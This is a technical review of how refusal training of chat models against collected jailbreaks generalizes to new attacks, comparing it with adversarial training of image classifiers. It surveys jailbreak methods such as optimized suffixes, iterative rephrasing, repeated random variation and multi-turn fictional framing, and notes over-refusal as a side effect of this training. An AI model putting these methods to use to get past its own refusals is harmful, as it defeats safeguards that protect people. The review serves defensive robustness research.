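# How language-model refusal training against found jailbreaks generalizes to held-out attacks

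## Refusal training, jailbreaks and four senses of a held-out attack

Developers fine-tune chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, like helping with a fraud or a weapon. This fine-tuning is called refusal training. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a harmful request anyway. Users have been finding and sharing jailbreaks since ChatGPT first came out.

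Developers respond by collecting jailbreaks, or generating them automatically, and fine-tuning the model to refuse those prompts too. This is a form of adversarial training, or training on inputs chosen because they make the current model fail. The new model usually resists the attacks in its training data. It is much harder to establish whether it also resists other attacks, partly because researchers use "held-out attack" to mean at least four different things.

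### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a broad corpus that includes plenty of harmful material. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this in two stages for its reasoning models o1 and o3. In the first stage, a model receives a prompt together with the written safety policy, reasons about the policy, and answers. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing or complying when it should.

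This kind of training makes the model decide whether to refuse based on how the request looks. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the blunt one and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets $s$ to 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the answer was. OpenAI calls the result safe-completions. The model still refuses plainly harmful requests. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training and refusal training did about equally well on openly malicious prompts, but safe-completion training was safer on dual-use ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive answers, still describes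 refusal training as the most common approach.

### Jailbreaks and the main kinds of attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the definition of a jailbreak that much later work follows: an attacker submits a modified prompt $P'$ to get an on-topic answer to a prompt $P$ that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In the paper's setting, the attacker has only the chat window and cannot see the model's weights or control its hidden instructions.

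They also offered two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for being both helpful and safe, and a prompt can set one goal against the other. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than refusal training does, so the model can understand some prompts that it has never learned to refuse. If the second hypothesis is right, adding known jailbreaks to the training data widens the range that refusal training covers, and protection against held-out attacks depends on how far that range extends beyond the added examples.

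These remain hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test the second by combining techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

Five classes of attack come up often. A suffix attack appends an optimized string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to a request. The standard example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced to find one suffix that works for any request. A rephrasing attack rewrites the request in natural language, by hand or with another model. PAIR and TAP refine the wording over several rounds, while PAP uses a ready-made list of persuasion strategies.

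Attacks by repeated random variation send many randomly altered copies of one request and keep whichever gets through. Sending more copies raises the chance of success. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, at least one of a thousand copies would get through about 63% of the time. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation so that no single message has to look harmful. A survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, describes one version that approaches its goal through a series of questions inside a fictional story.

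Embedding-level attacks make a small continuous change, called a perturbation, to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model rather than to the text. The changed vectors need not correspond to any text, so a user at a chat window cannot carry out such an attack, but developers can generate one with little compute and train on it.

### The adversarial-training objective

The mathematics comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

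$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The set $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change.

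If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero, no attack in $S$ can succeed against the model on that data. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $S$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network either, so in practice the developer trains against whatever the chosen attack algorithm finds, and a better algorithm may find a stronger attack within $S$.

The language-model form needs more parts, because there is no single wrong label to avoid. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $y_s$. The attack searches a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of modified prompts for the one that makes the harmful answer most likely:

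$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

Training then minimizes a sum of three losses, the first two averaged over harmful requests and the third over a set $\mathcal{D}_u$ of ordinary prompts and good answers:

$$\underbrace{-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})\big)}_{\text{away}} \;+\; \underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ordinary ability}}$$

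The away term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the toward term raises the probability of the refusal. Without the third term, the model could achieve a low training loss by refusing everything. Even with it, adversarially trained models tend to become more likely to refuse harmless requests. This is called over-refusal, and researchers often measure it with the XSTest question set.

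Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced this combination of losses in *HarmBench* and used it in R2D2, a training method built on GCG. *MIXAT* (2025), which trains on rephrasings and embedding perturbations together, instead writes the away term as $\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})$. Both versions lower the probability of the harmful answer, but the *HarmBench* version levels off at zero once that answer is improbable, while the logarithm can keep falling without limit.

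The choice of $\mathcal{N}(x)$ decides which attack class the model trains against. It can be the set of all rephrasings of $x$, or $x$ followed by any string of $k$ tokens, or a small ball around the embedding of $x$. None of these is small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20, and a model that withstood every one of them would still carry no guarantee about a rephrasing. (Some defenses do without a search for bad prompts. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, pushes a model's internal states on harmful content away from their original direction.)

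### Threat models, success rates and HarmBench

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the limits on an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, claims about a defense are either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For image attacks, the usual limit on capability is the size of the perturbation. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit because the attacker can type anything.

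Attacks also differ in the attacker's access and budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights and gradients, attackers who can query it and see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only the generated text. Basic GCG needs the weights and gradients. They report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize one suffix of about 20 tokens. They assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all. A developer who hopes only to make misuse expensive would also need to know how much computing power breaking the defense takes.

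The basic measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the answers. It agreed with human labels about 93% of the time, compared with about 70% for the older method of searching the output for stock refusal phrases. The classifier counts a model's clear attempt to comply as a successful attack even if, say, the resulting code does not run, so that a weak model is not rated safer just because it is less capable.

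One attack gives one ASR, but a real attacker can try several. Combined ASR is the share of requests on which at least one attack in a suite $A$ succeeds:

$$\text{combined ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{a \in A} s_{a,j}$$

where $s_{a,j}$ is 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $j$, and 0 otherwise. *MIXAT* calls this ALO-ASR, for "at least one". The idea is older: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an attack paper on image defenses, recommended scoring each image by the best attack against it.

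Whether a paper reports the average or the combined attack success rate (ASR) matters a good deal. In *MIXAT*'s tests of Llama 3 8B without any added defense, the plain request and six attacks had success rates between 22.5% and 82.5%, averaging about 48%, while the combined ASR was 90%.

Most of the papers that report such numbers draw their requests from HarmBench, a benchmark Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. The first evaluation tested 33 models against 18 attack methods, and no model resisted every attack. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the requests, as Nasr and colleagues did for their jailbreak tests in October 2025.

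### What "held-out" can mean

**New requests.** The weakest test keeps the attack and changes the request. For example, a developer trains against a suffix attack on some harmful requests and then runs the same attack on others. HarmBench supports this test with an official split of 100 validation and 410 test behaviors, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviors or on anything semantically identical to them.

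**A left-out family.** Here the developer trains on one class of attack and tests on another, suffixes first and rephrasings afterwards, for instance. A defense can do beautifully on new requests and fail this test completely. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an undefended model has an ASR of 65% under either attack, and that after training on suffix attacks it scores:

| | Suffix attack (in training) | Rephrasing attack (left out) |
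|---|---|---|
| Requests used in training | 2% | 58% |
| New requests | 4% | 61% |

The suffix column shows the defense generalizing to new requests, with an ASR of 4% against 2% on familiar ones. But across the bottom row, the combined ASR on new requests is at least 61%, barely below the undefended 65%. A paper that printed only the suffix column would be accurate but would badly mislead its readers. Averaging the bottom row to 32.5% would not help much, since that is still far below the combined ASR.

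In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a real case of the top right cell, where the request is familiar and the attack is not. They took 32 harmful prompts from, or modeled on, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, the sort of material that had informed safety training. They then tried new attacks with these prompts on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and the attacks succeeded on all 32. Those models are long obsolete, but Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert humans still routinely found attacks that worked on the leading models of the day.

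How much two attack families differ is a matter of judgment. *MIXAT* trains on PAP prompts and tests against PAIR and TAP, among other attacks. All three rephrase the request, so success against PAIR and TAP is weaker evidence of generalization than success against GCG would be.

**A later attack.** When researchers hold out a known family of attacks, they still know what is in the test, and may have tried several versions of the defense before choosing the one that did well. They cannot do this with an attack published after the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients* includes future attacks in its standard for a strong defense, which must withstand them as well as existing ones within its threat model. However, a later attack can still be similar to those used in training, such as a faster way of finding suffixes published a year after a defense that trained on suffixes.

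An **adaptive attack** is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines it as an attack built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how the defense works, and limited only by the threat model. Defenders can and should attempt such attacks themselves before they publish, but they don't always do it well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen image defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

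The opposite of an adaptive attack is a static attack set, a fixed collection of prompts made without regard to the defense. Much of the published evidence falls between the two. For example, when researchers rerun GCG on a defended model, they optimize the suffixes against that model's weights but don't adapt the method to the defense. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as adaptive, particularly on a small budget.

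Mazeika and colleagues held that a ready-made set of attacks makes it easier to determine robustness for defenses inside the model, rather than filters around it. Carlini and colleagues had argued the opposite about images five years earlier. They said that researchers tuned the existing attacks against the existing defenses, so those attacks have a good chance of doing poorly against a new defense, whether or not it is any good.

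## What a decade of adversarial training on image classifiers showed

By 2019, when Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on ready-made attacks, researchers had spent five years publishing defenses for image classifiers and nearly as long breaking them. Their record is useful because attacks on image classifiers are much easier to define and score than jailbreaks. The attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and changes the pixels slightly until the model assigns a wrong label. A numerical limit restricts how much the attacker can change the image, and no judge is needed to decide whether the attack worked.

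Many of the results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker can usually change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as $\epsilon = 8/255$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, lists an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% robust accuracy.

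### One-step attacks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model with weights $w$, a change $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ increases the output most by choosing $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output then increases by $\epsilon m n$. This increase can be large even when each pixel changes too little to notice, because an image has thousands of pixel values and their effects add up.

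For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation, so it is fast enough to run inside training. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, training on FGSM examples cut a network's error under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on random noise of the same size, and the error under attack stayed at 86.2%, so the gain came from training on the most damaging changes. The 17.9% was measured on new images under the same attack, which is the weakest sense of "held-out".

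In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used a network that two of them had earlier helped train on a one-step attack, with images from the much larger ImageNet photo collection. They tested it against a slightly different version of that attack. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Undefended network | Trained on the one-step attack |
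|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step (in training) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adding a small random step before the gradient step raises the defended network's error to 64.8%, close to the undefended network's error under the original attack. The first two rows alone would suggest that the defense had nearly solved the problem.

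Training can lower the loss under a one-step attack in two ways. It can make the network hard to fool, or it can make the loss surface curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide and the attack produces weak examples. Much of what training had done was the second. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find on an undefended network, but only 7% on the trained network. The random nudge works because it moves the image out of the curved region before the gradient is computed. The bottom row of the table is suspicious for the same reason, since attacks computed without access to the defended network did better (36.3%) than attacks computed on it directly (26.6%).

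To fix this, they made some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. This helped against attackers without the weights. For a larger network, the worst error rate over a set of attacks built on networks left out of training fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with an error rate of 20.2% on clean images. It did not help against an attacker who had the weights and used the random nudge or took several steps.

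They also took part in a 2017 competition that ranked defenses by average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The winning entry averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% on some of the attacks. Language-model jailbreaks show the same gap between average and combined success rates.

### A multi-step attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the allowed limits and repeats

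$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back inside the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck before it finds the worst case. To test how close it comes, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. From this, the paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD would also resist every other gradient attack within the same limits, including those that nobody has invented yet.

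Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per example. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack it had trained on, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Networks trained on FGSM at the same $\epsilon$ had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, which is fair, since the network misclassified more than half of the images under the twenty-step attack.

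The figure has held up well, though. In 2018 independent attackers got the accuracy down to 47%, no lower than the twenty-step attack had. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the published network with a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack and got 44.04%, down from an earlier 47.04%. A three-point drop after three years is very small by the standards of this literature.

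Later work showed that training against a one-step attack can give nearly as much robustness as training against a multi-step one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) got 45% accuracy against PGD from six minutes of one-step training with a random start. A network trained this way later scored 43.21% against AutoAttack, close to the score of Mądry's network. But during one-step training, a network can abruptly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Wong and Rice call this catastrophic overfitting and suspect that it spoiled earlier attempts at one-step training.

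### The re-tests

Most other defenses did much worse when outsiders attacked them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Six of these failed completely under new attacks, and the seventh failed in part. The two that survived were Mądry's and a closely related defense whose designers had claimed much less robustness.

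The attackers in the re-test worked around three kinds of useless gradient. When the gradient didn't exist because some step in the defense was not smooth, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation. When the defense was random, so that each gradient reflected only one draw, they averaged the gradient over many draws. When the gradient vanished or exploded on its way through a very deep computation, they rewrote the problem in different variables.

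Thermometer encoding shows how this happens when a defense also includes adversarial training. The defense turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Gradients can't pass through that conversion. The designers built an attack that worked despite this, trained against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and his co-authors used a smooth approximation of the conversion to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. As in the one-step experiments, the network had trained on a weak attack and had little resistance to a stronger one.

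The same paper listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attackers without the weights beat attackers with them, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate, or an attacker with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Other researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, particularly among defenses that add random noise. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeated combinations of weak defenses about as easily as the individual defenses.

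By 2020 nearly all designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past thirteen defenses from the three main machine-learning conferences, one for each distinct idea. They could reduce most of the thirteen to the accuracy of a baseline model. Known techniques were enough, but they had to be fitted to each defense, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Many of the designers had combined a new idea with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger. Often it was weaker than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues repeated Tramèr and colleagues' exercise on twelve language-model defenses.

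Croce and Hein instead designed AutoAttack to test robustness without requiring a skilled attacker. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

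The variety of attacks matters as much as their strength. One of the defenses in both re-tests, *k*-winners-take-all, sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so small changes to the input make the output jump around. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The attack that looks for the smallest change left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Random search lowered it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

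The RobustBench leaderboard now uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so designers can tune a defense to it just as they tuned defenses to PGD. The maintainers acknowledge this in the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, and ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

### Other kinds of perturbation

These results concern better searches within one set of limits on the attacker. Adversarial training has a poorer record against attacks under a different set of limits.

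The rule used so far, that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of their absolute sizes. Moving all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of $\ell_2$ size $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, well over the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. But an attacker who stays within that $\ell_2$ limit can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and a guarantee for one does not cover much of what the other allows.

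Some protection can carry over to types of changes not used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes, also kept good accuracy under fairly large $\ell_2$ changes. But they measured this with PGD, so the result depends on PGD being a good attack in that setting.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to different kinds of change must trade off in a simple statistical setting. They also found a trade-off in practice, where networks trained on several kinds of change at once did worse on each kind than networks trained on that kind alone. On MNIST, training against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, again because of obfuscated gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation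 Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from fresh random points, which could have lowered the accuracies further.

The models in these experiments were trained on every kind of change they were tested on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied changes that the developer didn't anticipate, which is closer to defending a chat model. They built a test suite for ImageNet models with four new attacks, including simulated fog and snow that the attacker shapes to cause errors. Existing defenses provided little robustness to these attacks, and good $\ell_\infty$ scores were a poor predictor of how well a model would withstand them. Kaufmann led a later, more hopeful version of the work, which included eighteen new attacks and identified several techniques that improve robustness to unforeseen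 attacks.

Which attacks a given defense will extend to is poorly understood, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks. Most of the work it covers deals with image changes too small to see. Regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss, does improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, but stronger regularization lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Overfitting, data and scale

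Adversarial training can also fail on new images under the same attack used in training. Ordinary deep networks can usually be trained for a very long time without harm, so developers got used to training for as long as they could. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. They found this on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbation limits.

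Stopping training early counters this overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains of virtually every recent algorithmic improvement on adversarial training. They tried other standard remedies for overfitting, and none used alone did significantly better than early stopping. Their early-stopped network was 53.42% accurate under AutoAttack, nine points above Mądry's, though it is also a wider network.

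Why should robust learning overfit when ordinary learning doesn't? Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave part of an answer with a toy problem. Suppose that there are two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and each example is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z$$

where $\theta$ has $d$ coordinates of size 1, $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. The learner averages $n$ labeled examples to get an estimate $w$ of $\theta$, and classifies a new $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$.

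With one example, the useful part of $w^\top x$ is about $d$ and the noise in it is about $c^2 d$. If $c$ is small the useful part wins, so a single example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by $\epsilon$. This shifts $w^\top x$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. After $n$ examples, the noise left in each coordinate of $w$ has size about $c\,d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, and so the noise alone gives the attacker about

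$$\epsilon\, d \cdot \frac{c\,d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

To keep this below $d$, the learner needs more than about $c^2\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. That number grows with the square root of the dimension, whereas one example was enough without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs this many, up to a logarithmic factor. More examples are needed because the noise left in the weights averages out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that lines up with it.

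The formula assumes Gaussian data, so it can't give a reliable estimate for real photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Still, the main gains on RobustBench fit the idea that more training data improves robustness. A method that used extra unlabeled images reached 59.53% in 2019. By November 2020 the top entry, also with extra data, had 65.87%. *Initial Query*, a test log on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a later copy of the table with 71.07% at the top. That result came from a 2023 network trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

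Robustness also depends on model size. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD might learn nothing and assign every image to the same class, while larger versions of it could learn to classify images under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They used these results to train a network with about 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best, with less compute.

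But their fitted curves level off at about 90%, and accuracy rises so slowly that they consider it impractical to get far past 74% by scale alone. They also showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of those images no longer clearly match their labels. This flaw in the test explains part of the remaining gap, but not the roughly sixteen points between 74% and 90%. Those points are still missing on tiny photographs in ten classes, for a kind of attack that researchers had been training against since 2014.

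### Lessons that can be tested elsewhere

Each of the following predictions about adversarial training could be false for other kinds of models, including language models.

1. A model trained against a weak search will lose much of its measured robustness to a stronger search within the same limits.
2. A model trained against a strong search will lose only a few points to later attacks within those limits.
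3. Where attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them, the published robustness figure is too high.
4. An outsider who designs an attack for a particular defense will usually beat the success rate that its designers reported, even if they tried adaptive attacks themselves.
5. Adding a new defensive idea to adversarial training will lower robustness if it weakens the attack used in training.
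6. Training on one kind of change will protect less well against another kind than training on that other kind would, and training on both will cost something on each.
7. With long enough training, robustness will go on rising on the training inputs while it falls on new ones.
8. More data and larger models will raise robustness to the attacks in training, by less and less for each increase in computing.

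## Theory of when training on some attacks protects against others

Results on image classifiers show that protection carries over to some new attacks and not to others, but they give no general rule for predicting which. Three theoretical papers on language models derive conditions under which training on a limited set of attacks helps against attacks outside it, and a fourth derives conditions under which some jailbreak always remains. Each relies on assumptions that real chat models may not meet.

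### Poor coverage and weak search

An adversarially trained model may refuse a request that carries an optimized suffix, yet comply when a user translates the same request into a less common language or puts it in the past tense. These rewordings are ordinary language that the training data didn't cover, and nobody optimized them against the model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by splitting the error of adversarial training into two parts.

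Let $q$ be the distribution of natural prompts $x$ and the harmful responses $y$ that go with them. The robust loss $\ell(x,y)$ at one prompt is the inner maximum from Mądry and colleagues' objective, taken here over a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes to the prompt's embedding. The population robust risk $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over $q$, and this is what the developer would like to lower. But the developer has only $n$ training prompts, and at each one the attack algorithm finds some loss $\hat\ell$ that may fall short of the true maximum $\ell$. In symbols, the training loss is too optimistic by

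$$R_{\text{pop}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\ell_i \;=\; \underbrace{R_{\text{pop}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i}_{\text{coverage error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \hat\ell_i)}_{\text{search error}}$$

Many image defenses failed because of search error. Hu and colleagues argue that work on language models has focused on this error and neglected coverage, even though a small dataset leaves out most of natural language. Robust learning also needs more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues showed for images.

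The two errors correspond to two kinds of jailbreak. Some prompts are likely to come before a harmful answer in natural text. These tend to work on many models because developers train their models on much of the same text. Other prompts exploit quirks of one network and transfer poorly. Hu and colleagues put suffix attacks and repeated random variation in this second group. A better search during training helps against the second group but may not help against the first.

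### A bound for generated prompts

To reduce coverage error, a developer needs many more prompts from $q$, and nobody can sample from $q$ on demand. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model as a stand-in. An ordinary chat model produces a response to a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses jointly, so it can also work backwards and fill in prompts for a given harmful response. Their theorem limits how misleading the stand-in can be:

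$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average robust loss when the harmful responses come from $q$ and the prompts come from the diffusion model. $M$ is a cap on the size of the loss, so $|\ell| \le M$ everywhere. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the average total variation distance, over harmful responses, between the distributions of true and generated prompts for each response. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

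The proof is short. Fix a harmful response, and let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the true and generated probabilities of each prompt. Both risks average the same loss with different weights, so they differ by at most

$$\Big|\sum_x \ell(x,y)\,\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\Big| \;\le\; M\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| \;=\; 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

because total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Averaging over responses gives the theorem.

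With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. If training lowers the risk on generated prompts to $-0.8$, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, the risk on natural prompts is at most $-0.6$. For a loss that is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the same argument limits the difference to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so an attack success rate of 5% on generated prompts would mean at most 15% on natural ones.

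Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate it. It depends on the true probability of every prompt that might go with a harmful response. A developer has only samples, and there are so many possible prompts that the same one almost never appears twice. Finding a kind of prompt that the generator writes too rarely can show that $\varepsilon$ is large. If past-tense prompts make up a tenth of the natural prompts for some response and the generator never writes one, the distance for that response is at least 0.1. But $\varepsilon$ may be large even if a developer finds no such gap, because the generator may miss a kind of prompt that nobody has thought to check.

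The training procedure also departs from the theorem. The training loss uses logarithms of probabilities, which have no lower limit, so $M$ exists only if the developer clips the loss. Hu and colleagues also keep only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 generated prompts. That may well be sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover training on a selection from the generator's output instead of its full distribution.

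Even with a perfect generator, the bound would guarantee only average performance. If one natural prompt in a thousand gets through, $R_{\text{pop}}$ barely rises, but an attacker can find that prompt and use it every time. The bound covers held-out attacks that are new requests, and it covers left-out attack families to the extent that they occur in natural language, as translation does. It does not protect against an adaptive attacker who looks for rare prompts. It covers a later attack only if that attack's prompts resemble draws from $q$, or changes within $\Delta$ around such draws.

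### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attack

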